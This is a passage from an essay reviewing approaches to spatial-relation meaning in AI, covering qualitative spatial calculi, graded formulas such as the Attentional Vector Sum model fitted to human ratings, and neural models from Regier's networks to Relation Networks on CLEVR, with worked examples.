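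The program had to work out which details of the gears' outlines affected their contacts before it could safely simplify the outlines. Smoothing each outline before comparing it with its neighbour could have removed the detail that makes the gears jam. The distance between the escape wheel and the pallets also had to be accurate to 0.1%, and the researchers corrected their measurements by trial and error. This supports the claim that reasoning about mechanisms requires numbers, but using them still left a lot of work to people.

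The same shape can need different qualitative descriptions in different situations. If you push a book across a table at one end of its spine, it turns, but if you push in the middle, it slides straight. So a useful description divides the spine at the middle. Forbus points out that if you drive a nail through the book near a corner, the book turns around the nail when pushed, and the division has to move.

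### Maps and sentences

The philosopher Aaron Sloman had defended diagrams twenty years earlier on different grounds. Sloman (1971), in *Interactions Between Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Fregean and analogical representations. Fregean representations, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, are sentence-like. The structure of the phrase "the brother of the wife of Tom" reflects a way of finding someone and doesn't resemble the person found. In an analogical representation, such as a map or scale model, relations between the parts stand for relations between the parts of the thing represented. The correspondence can be complicated. If one mark is above another in a picture of a room, the object it depicts may be higher up or further away, depending on whether the marks belong to a wall or a floor.

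Sloman argues that we can reason validly with pictures. If we draw circle A inside circle B, and circle C apart from B, then A must be apart from C, just as the key in the box had to be apart from the bag. He also thinks analogical representations can be more efficient for spatial tasks. Moving one dot on a map updates a town's relation to every other town, whereas a list of sentences might need dozens of changes. Sentences are more general, since the same notation can describe chemistry, music and politics.

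Missing information is also hard to represent in a picture. An RCC-8 description can leave open how a key and a coin in the same drawer are related, but an ordinary drawing has to show them in a particular arrangement. A conclusion based on that drawing may rely on a detail that the artist made up.

Sloman's distinction between analogical and sentence-like representations only partly matches the poverty conjecture's distinction between qualitative and quantitative ones. A list of coordinates is sentence-like but numerical, while a reader can draw the conclusion from the circles without measuring them. Sloman's claim is also weaker, because he argues that analogical representations are often more efficient for spatial problems, not that sentence-like ones cannot solve them.

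Neither argument mentions neural networks, but the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky compared them directly with symbolic systems in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990, reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991). He argues that purely symbolic systems are poor at representing uncertain, approximate and analogical links between things. A logical rule applies only when its conditions match exactly. He thinks purely numerical networks reason badly, partly because they have too little short-term memory to keep intermediate results apart. He also doubts that any single measure of similarity is enough, because two armchairs can be equally good to sit in but very different to carry upstairs. He concludes that a machine needs several kinds of representation and some way of managing them.

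Minsky was describing the small networks of the time. Language models in 2026 can write out intermediate steps and read them back, which gives them some of the memory he found missing, so his claim that networks inherently reason badly is less convincing now. But his point about near misses still applies to RCC-8, which doesn't distinguish the cup just above its saucer from one in another room.

### How much a composition table settles

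Cohn and Renz reply that later research tends to "refute, or at least weaken" the poverty conjecture. Researchers have since developed calculi for topology, direction, distance, shape and size. The calculi's composition tables are fairly sparse, meaning many entries leave only a few relations possible, so transitivity supports useful inferences in more than one dimension.

We can check this against the RCC-8 table, which Cohn's lecture slides, *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning*, present with a reference to the conjecture. Excluding the trivial entries for "equal", the table has 49 entries. Twelve leave only one possible relation, and only three rule out nothing. That is much better than "virtually useless", the phrase Forbus and colleagues use for weak qualitative representations of space.

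But all twelve of those entries involve one region being inside another, the kind of relation the 1991 paper had already exempted. The nine entries that combine only disconnection, touching and partial overlap each leave at least five of the eight relations possible. Touching followed by partial overlap, roughly the "abut" and "overlap" of the original argument, rules out three. The table does contain useful information, but it is concentrated roughly where the conjecture predicts.

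The table does not help with the wheels either, because they are externally connected whatever their sizes. Forbus and colleagues called an early version of Randell and Cohn's theory the most promising attempt of its kind, but doubted that it could handle mechanisms without something like a metric diagram. Cohn and Renz partly agree. They say that robot navigation ultimately requires numbers and that engineering design normally does too, though a qualitative description can be enough for the early stages of both.

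One of the researchers who proposed the conjecture had already co-written an apparent counterexample. In *Reasoning About Kinematic Topology*, Faltings, Baechler and Primus (1989) describe a purely qualitative way to analyse mechanisms, which they call "an existence proof" that such analysis is possible. The method can work even from imprecise sketches, but its results are almost always ambiguous. Whether it refutes the conjecture depends on how much a representation must determine to count as general-purpose. I think it refutes only the strongest reading, that no purely qualitative account of motion is possible.

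### Symbols can include numbers

This argument does not show that symbolic AI cannot handle space, because symbolic systems can include numbers. "Gear 3 has a radius of 12 mm" is a symbolic statement that contains a number. In *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) list the idea that symbolic systems must be non-numerical among common misconceptions and cite the clock research as a counterexample. They also argue that symbolic descriptions of relations are essential to explaining human thought, and that the numerical vectors inside neural networks are not enough. Forbus, at least, never took the poverty conjecture as a reason to replace symbols with networks.

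The argument still applies to vocabularies that leave out measurements. No short list of relations chosen in advance is likely to settle every question about what fits or moves. But the argument does not show that neural networks are necessary, since CLOCK got its results without one. A network might be a good way to obtain the measurements that the researchers traced by hand, but that would have to be shown separately.

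The limit is also less severe for ordinary words than for clocks, because saying that a cup is near a lamp doesn't require an accuracy of 0.1%. But even if a metric diagram puts the cup 40 cm from the lamp, a program still needs some way to decide how well "near" fits that distance.

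## The view that graded formulas fitted to people's judgements are enough

Some researchers think that logic lacks a way to express degree, and that a formula can provide one without a large network. A cup 40 cm from a lamp is fairly near it, and a cup 60 cm away is a little less near. A relation that either holds or doesn't cannot express this difference, and neither can the egg-yolk representation if both positions are in the white. A formula can express it by giving nearness a score that falls smoothly as distance increases. The formula has a few adjustable numbers, which researchers set by comparing its scores with people's judgements.

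### Maps of "above" and "near"

Many of these formulas build on ratings that the psychologists Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler published in 1996. As Kelleher and Costello describe the experiment, people saw an O in the middle of an invisible seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other 48 cells. Each picture came with a sentence such as "the X is above the O", and people rated how well it described the picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). A word's spatial template is the set of average ratings for all the cells.

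The ratings for "near to" fall gradually as the X moves away from the O, but stay above the minimum even at the edge of the grid. The template for "above" has good, acceptable and bad regions, arranged symmetrically around the line that runs straight up from the O. Ratings drop towards the bottom of the scale as the angle from that line approaches 90 degrees.

People in this experiment judged sentences that someone else had written. Kelleher and Costello warn that the participants may have been more generous than they would be as speakers. Someone might accept "above" for an X far off to one side but never choose the word to describe it. A robot that has to both follow and give instructions may therefore need two versions of the template.

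Logan and Sadler also proposed that people apply a template in four steps. A listener links the two nouns to objects in view, settles on a frame of reference, lays the template over the landmark, and finds how well it fits the target's position. The formulas in this section mostly deal with the last two steps. A table of 48 ratings covers only one small landmark, so a program needs formulas to deal with long shelves and tall cupboards as well.

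### The Attentional Vector Sum model

When a landmark is wide, the angle depends on which point of the landmark you measure from. A ball hanging over the right-hand end of a long shelf is straight above the nearest part of the shelf but well to the right of the shelf's centre. Regier and Carlson (2001), in *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception*, proposed measuring from every point of the landmark and giving some points more weight than others. They called this the Attentional Vector Sum (AVS) model, because the weights represent how much attention a viewer pays to each point. The idea of adding up vectors came from neuroscience. Researchers had found, for example, that a weighted sum over many neurons, each tuned to its own direction, could predict the direction of a monkey's arm movement.

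Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle, in *Modeling the Directionality of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, set out the whole calculation. For "above", it goes as follows:

1. Find the focus F, the point on top of the landmark that is directly below the target, or as close to directly below it as possible.
2. Give each point i of the landmark a weight, aᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / (λσ)). Here dᵢ is the distance from that point to F, σ is the distance from F to the target, and λ is an adjustable number. The weight is 1 at F and shrinks with distance from it. If the target is close, the weight is concentrated around F. If the target is far away, it spreads over more of the landmark.
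3. Draw a vector vᵢ from each point to the target, multiply it by the point's weight, and add up the results: direction = Σ aᵢvᵢ.
4. Measure the angle δ between this sum and the vertical, and convert it into a score: g(δ) = slope · δ + intercept. The slope is negative, so a larger angle gives a lower score.
5. Compute a height term from the target's height y: height(y) = [sig(y − hightop, highgain) + sig(y − lowtop, 1)] / 2. "Hightop" and "lowtop" are the heights of the highest and lowest points on the landmark's upper surface, and sig(x, gain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain · x)). This function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from well below zero to well above it.
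6. Multiply the two: above = g(δ) · height(y).

Kluth and colleagues fitted the four adjustable numbers to Regier and Carlson's ratings and got λ = 0.189, slope = −0.005 per degree, intercept = 0.973 and highgain = 0.083, with scores running from 0 to 1.

This example applies the model to a thin, flat bar of 81 points, spaced one unit apart, and a target 20 units beyond the bar's right-hand end and 40 units above it. The height term depends on the unit of length, so we assume the units are those of the fit. F is the right-hand end of the bar. The distance σ from F to the target is √(20² + 40²) = 44.7, so λσ is about 8.45. The table shows five of the 81 points.

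| Distance from F | Weight | Vector to the target (across, up) | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (20, 40) | (20, 40) |
| 10 | 0.31 | (30, 40) | (9.2, 12.3) |
| 20 | 0.094 | (40, 40) | (3.8, 3.8) |
| 40 | 0.009 | (60, 40) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| 80 | 0.0001 | (100, 40) | (0.0, 0.0) |
| Sum over all 81 points | 8.96 | | (251, 358) |

The sum points 35 degrees away from the vertical. The angle would be 27 degrees if measured from the end of the bar alone and 56 if measured from the centre, so including the rest of the bar moves the result a little way towards the angle from the centre. The angle gives a score of 0.973 − 0.005 × 35 = 0.80. The target is well above the bar, so the height term is 0.98 and barely changes the score. The final score is 0.78, or about 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, so "above" fits quite well but not perfectly.

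Regier and Carlson had collected ratings for 337 target positions above ten types of landmark. With the same four settings for all the ratings, the model's typical error was about 7% of the scale (a normalised root mean square error of 0.0735), or two-thirds of a point out of nine. That is impressive for a formula with so few settings. To test whether the model was just fitting noise, Kluth and colleagues fitted the settings to a random 70% of the ratings and predicted the other 30%. They repeated this 101 times and found no sign of serious overfitting.

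The formula is less convincing outside the positions used to fit it. With the same settings, a target exactly level with the bar has an angle of 90 degrees and a height term of 0.5, which together give a score of 0.26. That seems too high for a target that is not above the bar at all, especially since Logan and Sadler's ratings fall to the bottom of the scale there.

A good fit also doesn't show that people calculate this way. In eye-tracking experiments, people often looked from the target to the landmark, the reverse of the direction the model seems to assume. Kluth and colleagues built a version with a single vector from the target to a point in the landmark, and its error was almost the same (0.0776). The new version can also produce fewer patterns of ratings, so it is harder to attribute its success to flexibility. Psychologists still can't tell from these fits which mechanism people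 use, but either formula is good enough for someone who only wants a robot to use "above" sensibly.

The weights also make the model easy to extend. *Attention Unites Form and Function in Spatial Language* (Carlson, Regier and colleagues, 2004) gave extra weight to the parts of a landmark that matter for its use, so the same formula could reflect what objects are for as well as their shape.

### "Near" with other objects around

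AVS looks only at the target and the landmark. Kelleher and Costello's formula for "near" also takes account of other objects, in two stages. The absolute proximity of a point P to a landmark L is

prox_abs(L, P) = (1 − dist(L, P)) · salience(L)

where dist is the distance from L to P divided by the distance from L to the farthest point of the scene. Salience is a number between 0 and 1. It averages how much L stands out visually, which depends on its size and on how central it is to the viewer's focus, with how recently someone mentioned it. Large landmarks and recently mentioned ones therefore get a wider "near" region. The relative proximity subtracts the score of the strongest competitor:

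prox_rel(P, L) = prox_abs(L, P) − (the highest prox_abs at P for any other landmark)

"Near" applies if the result is above some threshold.

Suppose a shelf is 100 cm long, with a black box at the 50 cm mark and a blue box at 20 cm. Both boxes have a salience of 1, and the threshold is 0.1. The boxes are 30 cm apart and the ends of the shelf are 50 cm from the black box, so the blue box's proximity to the black box is 1 − 30/50 = 0.4. There are no competing objects and 0.4 is above the threshold, so "the blue box is near the black box" is acceptable.

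Now someone puts a green box, also with a salience of 1, at 40 cm. It is 20 cm from the blue box and 60 cm from the farther end of the shelf, so the blue box's proximity to it is 1 − 20/60 = 0.67. The relative proximity to the black box is 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27, and the description no longer applies. If the green box is instead at 60 cm, on the far side of the black one, the blue box's proximity to it is 1 − 40/60 = 0.33. The relative proximity to the black box is then 0.4 − 0.33 = 0.07, which is positive but below the threshold, so the program treats the description as ambiguous.

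To test the formula, Kelleher and Costello showed 48 images to twelve native English speakers. Each image had a landmark in the centre of a grid and a target in one of six positions. Forty-two of the images also had a competing object, in one of seven directions from the landmark and always at the same distance from it. The speakers rated the sentence "the [target] is near the [landmark]" from 0 to 9.

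Absolute proximity alone matched the average ratings closely, with a mean correlation of 0.93 over the seven groups of images that had a competitor. Relative proximity raised this to 0.99, though the improvement wasn't statistically reliable in any one group. The difference was clearer in a direct comparison, where the relative formula came closer to people's average rating for 28 of the 42 images with a competitor, and the absolute formula for the other 14.

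But the competitor's effect was small. When Kelleher and Costello fitted a separate equation to each person's ratings, the rating fell by an average of 2.17 for each unit of distance from the landmark, and rose by only 0.13 for each unit of distance from the competitor. For two of the twelve people, the rating fell slightly with distance from the competitor. The formula subtracts the competitor's score in full, so it probably makes competitors matter too much, at least when they are equally salient. Weighting the subtracted term might fix this, but would add one more number to fit.

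Dividing by the distance to the farthest point can even make a box score as nearer to the more distant of two landmarks. If the black box is again at 50 cm and the green one is at the end of the shelf, at 0, a blue box at 30 cm is 20 cm from the black box and 30 cm from the green one. But its score is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6 for the black box and 1 − 30/100 = 0.7 for the green one. This flaw is easy to find, because anyone can work through the formula by hand, and easy to repair, for example by dividing every distance by the same number.

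### Building a word from simpler factors

Kelleher and Costello tested "near" on coloured shapes, while *Modeling Semantics and Pragmatics of Spatial Prepositions via Hierarchical Common-Sense Primitives* (Platonov, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 52 computer-generated rooms full of furniture, appliances and food. Its models build on Platonov and Schubert's 2018 work, in which the researchers adjusted the numbers in the formulas by hand. In the 2021 version, people still write the structure of each formula, but a program learns the numbers from people's annotations, using the same kind of step-by-step error correction that trains a neural network.

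Each preposition is a tree of simpler relations, called factors, which the program combines by multiplying them, averaging them or taking the largest. For A near B, the tree works roughly like this:

1. Measure the distance between the centres of A and B. If either is flat, long and thin, or hollowed out, use the distance between their closest points where that is smaller. This deals with the chair that is near a wall but far from the wall's centre.
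2. Divide the distance by the combined size of the two objects, and turn the result into a score for how close they are relative to their size.
3. Average this with a score for how close they are relative to the whole room. The program learns how much each part should count.
4. Multiply by a size factor, which lowers the score by up to a tenth if A is bigger than B.
5. Multiply by a ranking factor, which lowers the score further if other objects are better candidates for being near B.

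Step 4 is a compromise on Herskovits's example of the bicycle and the house. It scores "a bookshelf near a banana" slightly lower than "a banana near a bookshelf", so the program favours the natural order when generating descriptions but can still interpret the odd one.

The final score is meant to estimate the probability that an arbitrary person would say the relation holds, whereas an AVS score estimates how well people think the word fits. If everyone finds "above" passable for some position, the fit is middling, but the probability that a person would say the relation holds may be high. Both scores run from 0 to 1, so researchers who combine them need to keep the difference in mind.

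Platonov and colleagues compared their trees with small neural networks, one for each word, trained on fewer than 7,000 annotations in total. The trees were more accurate for seven of the eleven relations, the networks were more accurate for three, and the two methods tied on "to the right of".

| Relation | Small network | Factor tree |
|---|---|---|
| near | 90% | 93% |
| on | 80% | 89% |
| touching | 76% | 99% |
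| in front of | 73% | 85% |
| next to | 97% | 95% |
| above | 100% | 90% |

The comparison between formulas and learning is unfair because the networks received only each object's centre, the box around it and the direction it faced, while the trees could also use its parts and more of its shape. That probably explains most of the gap for "touching". The networks were also tiny by the standards of 2026. Still, the results show that hand-written structure can make up for a lack of data. The biggest omission from the evaluation is "in", which Platonov and colleagues left out, along with "over" and "under", because they had too few annotations.

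### Several senses for one word

Richard-Bollans, Gómez Álvarez and Cohn (2023), in *Identifying and modelling polysemous senses of spatial prepositions in referring expressions*, modelled "in", "inside", "on", "on top of", "over", "above", "under", "below" and "against", but not "near". They built 67 virtual scenes of objects on and around tables. In a first task, 32 people saw a pair of objects and ticked every preposition that fitted. In a second, 29 people read a description such as "the object on the board" and picked the object that fitted it best. The researchers built their models from the first task and tested them on the second, always on scenes they had not used to build the models.

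The program measured ten features of each pair. Eight were geometric, such as the shortest distance, the amount of contact, and how much of the target was above the landmark or inside its bounding box. The other two came from a physics simulation. To measure support, the program removed the landmark and recorded how far the target fell. To measure what the researchers call location control, it pushed the landmark sideways and recorded how far the target moved with it. These features help with cases like the pear on top of the heap.

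The basic model describes each word by a prototype P, an ideal set of feature values, and scores a pair x by how close it comes:

typicality(x) = exp(−d(x, P)), where d(x, P) = √(w₁(x₁ − P₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − Pₙ)²)

The weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each feature matters. The prototype and the weights come from straight-line fits to the share of people who ticked the word. The prototype need not match any real example. If people tick "in" more often as containment rises, the program extends the line to the point where everyone would tick it and uses the containment value there for the prototype.

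Each model's score was based on how often it ranked two objects in the same order as people did, with more weight given to comparisons where people's choices differed clearly. The prototype model averaged 0.866, a small neural network averaged 0.863, and a "simple relation" model, with two or three hand-picked features for each word, averaged 0.830. The 0.003 difference between the prototype model and the network is negligible, since both averages varied by more than 0.06 from one set of test scenes to another.

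But one prototype cannot describe a word with several senses. An average of the book on the table, the clock on the wall and the balloon on the ceiling isn't a good example of any sense of "on". Richard-Bollans and colleagues therefore gave each word an ideal meaning made up of several conditions. In the ideal case of "on", the landmark supports the target, the target is above the landmark, and the two touch. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives 2³ = 8 possible senses, and each sense gets its own prototype and weights.

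The senses also need ranking. Suppose a book is on a table, and a box stands on the floor, touching the table's side. The box might be an excellent example of a weak sense of "on" (0.8) and the book a slightly worse example of the main sense (0.7). To stop the program choosing the box, the model multiplies each score by the average share of people who ticked "on" for that sense. If those shares are 0.9 for the main sense and 0.2 for the weak one, the book wins by 0.63 to 0.16. (The numbers here are only for illustration.)

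With several senses, the average rose to 0.892, against 0.872 for the single prototype and 0.885 for the network on the same tests. These differences are again small, but the researchers have better evidence that the senses matter. When they split each word by arbitrary features instead of its ideal meaning, the model did worse than a single prototype, 0.835 against 0.865, so the gain doesn't come merely from dividing the data. The score for "under" improved most, from 0.758 to 0.915.

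The score for "in" fell instead, from 0.829 to 0.784. An alternative model that split the senses by whether the landmark is a container scored 0.916, so the best way to divide one word into senses can work poorly for another. In the earlier comparison, the simple model used only containment and location control, and it scored 0.924 on "in", beating both the prototype and the network.

### The cost of each new word

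The main objection to this approach is that every word seems to need its own features, formula and tuning. Intuition isn't a reliable guide to the details either. For the simple model of "against", Richard-Bollans and colleagues imagined a bicycle leaning on a wall and set the ideal location control to 0.5. That model scored 0.667, while a prototype learned from the data scored 0.877. The numbers may also have to change with the setting. Platonov and colleagues expect the boundaries of some words to shift between indoor and outdoor scenes, and Richard-Bollans and colleagues make no claim beyond single rooms.

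Defenders can reply that the adjustable numbers are few (AVS has four) and that people can inspect them. Words can also share features. The prototype model used the same ten measurements for all nine prepositions, and a program learned its prototypes and weights, so nobody had to set them by hand. When a formula gives a wrong answer, its users can find out why. In one example from Platonov and colleagues, the program gives "A is to the right of B" a score of 0.72. When a user asks why, it works back through the tree and reports that A lies in the right direction (0.9) and is close enough (0.8). Multiplying the two scores gives 0.72. If the closeness score were only 0.4, the program would answer no and give the distance as the reason.

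I find this reply convincing about inspection but less convincing about the effort required. The formulas have few adjustable numbers partly because people have already done much of the fitting by deciding which features to measure and how to combine them, and nobody counts those decisions as parameters. A network needs more examples, but it doesn't need a researcher to make those decisions for each word.

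The formulas also depend on measurements that somebody has to supply. The designers of the virtual rooms modelled chairs with separate seats, legs and backs, and marked which way objects faced. The physics simulation needs complete three-dimensional shapes, and Kelleher and Costello's robot system relies on a separate vision program to find the objects and their positions. Given these measurements, a short formula can calculate how well "near" fits a cup and a lamp, but a photograph doesn't come with the distance between them.

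## The view that networks can learn spatial relations from examples

The most obvious argument for learning is that if a network can learn "near" from labelled pictures, nobody has to decide which features matter for the word or supply the distance between, for example, a cup and a lamp.

Another argument for learning is that languages divide spatial relations differently. In *Playpen*, Gasser and Colunga (1997) compare words for contact and containment. Spanish speakers can use "en" for all the arrangements compared, while English speakers divide them between "on" and "in". German speakers divide "on" further, using "auf" when the landmark is underneath and "an" when the target is fixed to an upright surface. Korean speakers distinguish a tight fit from a loose one. A hand-written formula for "in" is little help with Korean, whereas a network that learns needs only new examples. Children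 seem to learn from examples too. Gasser and Colunga cite research by Melissa Bowerman and colleagues, who found that Korean children learn to distinguish tight from loose fit early and show no sign of a general category of containment. That would be surprising if all children started with the same concepts and only had to attach words to them.

Learning also allows perception and meaning to develop together. When a network learns both at once, a wrong answer about "above" can change which visual features it extracts and how it uses them. If a system instead applies a formula for "above" to the output of a separate vision program, adjusting the formula won't fix the program when it misplaces a lamp.

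### Regier's movies

Terry Regier, who later helped to design the Attentional Vector Sum model, built an early learner of this kind. Regier (1996), in *The Human Semantic Potential*, describes a network that watched simple movies and learned spatial words from English, German, Russian, Japanese and Mixtec, a language of Mexico. Tabor, in a 1997 review of the book, explains the design, which works roughly like this:

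1. The network receives a short movie, a series of coarse images in which a flat target moves relative to a flat landmark. If nothing moves, one image is enough. The input marks which shape is the target, and a label gives one word that fits.
2. Built-in detectors measure directions in each frame, such as the angle between the vertical and a line joining the centres of the two shapes. Other detectors compare the shapes to find out whether they touch and whether one contains the other.
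3. More built-in nodes record the highest, lowest and average values of these measurements over the whole movie. When a ball rolls through a box, for instance, containment is absent at the start and the end but reaches a high value in between.
4. The remaining nodes learn how to combine the measurements. There is one output for each word, and the usual step-by-step error correction adjusts the weights.

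Regier (1991), in *Learning Object-Relative Spatial Concepts in the L0 Project*, gives the formula for the nodes that compare directions in an earlier version:

response = exp(−[(sin θ − sin θ₀)² + (cos θ − cos θ₀)²] / σ²)

Here θ is the direction from the landmark to the target, measured where the two are closest, θ₀ is the node's preferred direction, and σ is its tolerance. A node whose preferred direction is straight up and whose tolerance is 0.5 has a response of 1 for a target directly overhead, 0.62 for one 20 degrees off, and 0.10 for one 45 degrees off. Some of the nodes start with arbitrary preferred directions and learn useful ones along with their tolerances, so nobody has to specify in advance that "up" matters. Others take their preferred direction from the landmark's own axes, so the same network can learn words that use different frames of reference.

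Mixtec provides a good test of this, because its speakers use body-part words for spatial relations. They describe the area above a tree as the tree's head. The word for "belly" covers both the area in front of an upright object, where a person's belly would be, and the area below a horizontally extended object, where an animal's would be. A designer who knew only English would be unlikely to write a formula for this word. Regier's 1991 network learned it, along with five other Mixtec terms and ten English ones.

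### Learning "outside" without being corrected

Children hear plenty of correct uses of "above", but adults rarely point at something and say that it is *not* above the table. Regier wanted the network to learn under the same conditions, but positive examples alone don't show where a word stops applying. If the network sees four dots above a box, all labelled "above", the word could cover a small patch around the dots, everything higher than the box, or the whole picture.

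A possible solution is to assume that each relation has only one name, so that an example of "above" also counts as evidence against every other word. But a dot above a box is outside it as well, and this assumption would teach the network otherwise. Regier, in *Learning Perceptually-Grounded Semantics in the L0 Project*, kept the assumption but gave it much less weight:

E = ½ Σ [(t − o) / β]²

E is the total error that training is meant to reduce, t is the desired output for a word, and o is the actual output. For words that the label confirms, t is 1 and β is 1. For all the others, t is 0 and β is 32. Because the error is divided by β before it is squared, each of these doubtful negatives adds only 1/1,024 as much to E as a confirmed word with an error of the same size.

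A small calculation shows why this works. Suppose the training data label a certain position "outside" once and with other words six times, and the network's output for that position can take any value. The output for "outside" that minimises the error is 1 / (1 + 6/β²). Without weakening the negative evidence, β is 1 and the output is 0.14, so the network wrongly rejects the word. With β at 32, the output is 0.99. A position inside the box is never labelled "outside", so even weak negative evidence pushes the output towards 0 because there is no positive evidence to offset it.

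The results matched this reasoning. With no negatives, the network treated even the interior of the landmark as "outside". It learned the word very badly with full-strength negatives and well with weakened ones. Regier trained the network only on rectangles but tested it on a triangle, and it succeeded for all eight English words in the experiment. This is some evidence of success on the third rung of the ladder, new shapes. However, the targets were single points, and a triangle is not a very demanding new shape.

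### How much Regier built in

The network may have learned only part of this, because the detectors for contact and containment already provide most of what "on" and "inside" require. In the 1991 version with the Mixtec words, an ordinary program calculated the directions and a map of the landmark's interior before the network received any input, and the weights in the lower part of the network were frozen.

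Hogan, Diederich and Finn (1998), in *Selective Attention and the Acquisition of Spatial Semantics*, object that Regier's input also marks which shape is the target. A picture of a circle over a square is an example of "above" if the circle is the target and of "below" if the square is. The marking therefore solves the binding problem for the network. They also note that Regier trained the model separately for each language, with slight adjustments to the detectors, so one design could serve several languages but no single trained network handled them all.

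Tabor criticized Regier's predictions. Regier predicted, for example, that no language has two basic spatial words that differ only in the order of events along a path. But the model represents a movement only by its source, path and destination, so the prediction follows from that design choice, whatever the network learns. Tabor wanted to know which limits came from the learning itself, and thought Regier had not tried to find out.

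According to French (1999), another reviewer, Regier built so much into his model in response to the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who had complained that ordinary multi-layer networks can simulate almost anything and therefore explain very little. If a network could learn any imaginable spatial word, its success with English would not help explain why human languages have the words they do. Regier called his approach "constrained connectionism" and based the constraints, at least loosely, on what was known about human vision.

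This is a good defence of the model as a theory of human language, but a weaker one of the claim that learning is enough, because the network did not discover the features and only learned how to combine them. Learning to combine them still saves a good deal of design work. Platonov and colleagues had to design a separate tree of factors for each preposition, whereas Regier used the same detectors for words from five languages.

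### Moving the landmark to the centre

Regier's model also works in only one direction. Gasser and Colunga point out that it can name a relation but cannot take a phrase and find the object it describes. Richter, Lins and Schöner (2021), in *A Neural Dynamic Model of the Perceptual Grounding*, present a network that does both. It consists largely of neural fields, which are maps with a level of activity at every position. The activity u at position x changes over time according to this equation:

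τ u̇(x, t) = −u(x, t) + h + s(x, t) + ∫ k(x − x′) g(u(x′, t)) dx′

The constant τ sets the speed of change. Without input, activity settles at a resting level h, which is below zero. The input s, from the camera or other fields, can raise the activity. Because g is a smooth threshold, the last term takes effect only where activity rises above roughly zero. Active positions then strengthen their neighbours and suppress positions further away, and k gives the strength of the effect at each distance. This produces a stable peak of activity, which represents a decision such as "the target is here".

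To find "the red object above the green object", the model does the following:

1. A user switches on the nodes for "red" as target, "above" as relation and "green" as landmark.
2. The "red" node raises activity wherever the camera image is red. The red positions compete, and a single peak forms in the target field.
3. The "green" node does the same for green positions, but here several peaks can remain in the landmark field as candidates.
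4. The model shifts the target's activity so that the landmark is at the centre of the map. In one dimension, this amounts to subtraction. If the red object is at height 7 and the green one at height 4, the shifted peak is at +3, and heights of 12 and 9 give the same result.
5. The "above" node excites the part of the shifted map that lies above the centre. If the peak falls there, the model accepts the pair. If not, it rejects the red object, remembers having tried it, and selects another.
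6. The model shifts the accepted position back into the coordinates of the image, which picks out the right green object.

Because of the shift, the network can use the same connections for "above" wherever the objects are in the image. Richter and colleagues based the connections for their direction words on Logan and Sadler's ratings. The model behaved as expected in all 104 simulations they ran on videos of coloured objects. In 89 of these it had to find what a phrase described, and in the other 15 it had to produce a description. *Grounding Spatial Language in Perception by Combining Concepts* (Sabinasz and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to sentences with nested relations.

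Richter and colleagues fixed all their model's connections in advance and found the settings by hand, so the model shows that a network of this kind can apply "above" to a scene, but not that it could learn the word from examples. The model also lacks "near", "inside" and "touching", which Richter and colleagues list as open challenges, since they depend on sizes and boundaries as well as on the positions of the objects' centres.

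### Comparing every pair

Deep learning offered another way to apply a relation anywhere in an image. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, introduced the Relation Network, which answers a question q about a set of objects o₁, …, oₙ:

answer = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

Here g is a small neural network that processes one pair of objects at a time, and f is another that turns the sum of g's outputs into an answer. If the question is how many things are left of the green ball, g could in principle learn to output 1 when the first object is left of the second and the second is the green ball, and 0 otherwise. The sum would then be the answer. The same g processes every pair, so the network has to learn "left of" only once. Because g receives the two objects in order, it can distinguish "cup left of lamp" from "lamp left of cup".

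Earlier layers reduce the image to a grid of cells and tag each cell with its coordinates. The network is not given the objects, so g treats every cell as one, even a cell that shows only background. Four layers that each halve the resolution turn a 128-pixel-wide image into 8 × 8 = 64 cells, which form 4,096 ordered pairs. All the layers learn together, so training on errors in the answers also improves the visual features, whereas Regier's detectors were fixed.

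Santoro and colleagues tested the Relation Network on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Many of the questions, such as "What shape is the small object behind the grey sphere?", involve spatial relations. After training on about 700,000 questions, the network scored 95.5%. People scored 92.6%, and the best earlier network trained only on the pictures and questions had scored 68.5%.

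A simpler experiment isolated the effect of comparing pairs. The pictures showed six coloured squares and circles, and some of the questions asked for the shape of the object closest to, or furthest from, another. Across all questions about relations, the Relation Network got more than 94% right, while a network with ordinary layers in place of the pairwise module got 63%. On the closest and furthest questions, the ordinary network got 52.3%, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. Both networks did well on questions about only one object.

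The improvement came from structure that the researchers had built in, as they say themselves, but they built in much less than Regier did. The pairwise module contains nothing about vertical lines, contact or containment. Beating people at CLEVR reaches only the first rung of the ladder, because the test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures. The network also made mistakes that few people would make with a clear view, such as counting three objects to the left of a brown ball when there were four. Santoro and colleagues suspected that it had trouble with partly hidden objects and with questions that required precise positions.

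### Red cubes and identical shapes

Justin Johnson and colleagues, who made CLEVR, also released a version that tests networks on new combinations of colour and shape. In the training pictures, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swap the two sets of colours. Networks that did very well on the familiar combinations did much worse on the new ones. The accuracy of FiLM, a network Ethan Perez and colleagues published in 2018, fell from about 98% to about 76%.

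The networks may still have learned "left of", since the held-out combinations concern colour and shape, not position. But a network that mistakes a red cube for a cylinder will give wrong answers about what is left of the cube. The problem had been hidden behind high scores on CLEVR because colour reliably indicated shape in all the restricted training pictures.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) found in *Not-So-CLEVR* that some relations are much harder to learn than others. They trained ordinary image-recognition networks on 23 visual puzzles. Each puzzle had a hidden rule for sorting drawings into two groups, such as whether one shape was inside another or whether two shapes were identical. The networks generally learned the spatial rules easily but struggled with rules about sameness. In a follow-up experiment with simpler patterns, the networks easily learned to tell whether items were arranged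 horizontally or vertically, even as the images became larger and more varied. With the same changes, they had much more difficulty learning to tell whether two items were the same, and sometimes failed altogether.

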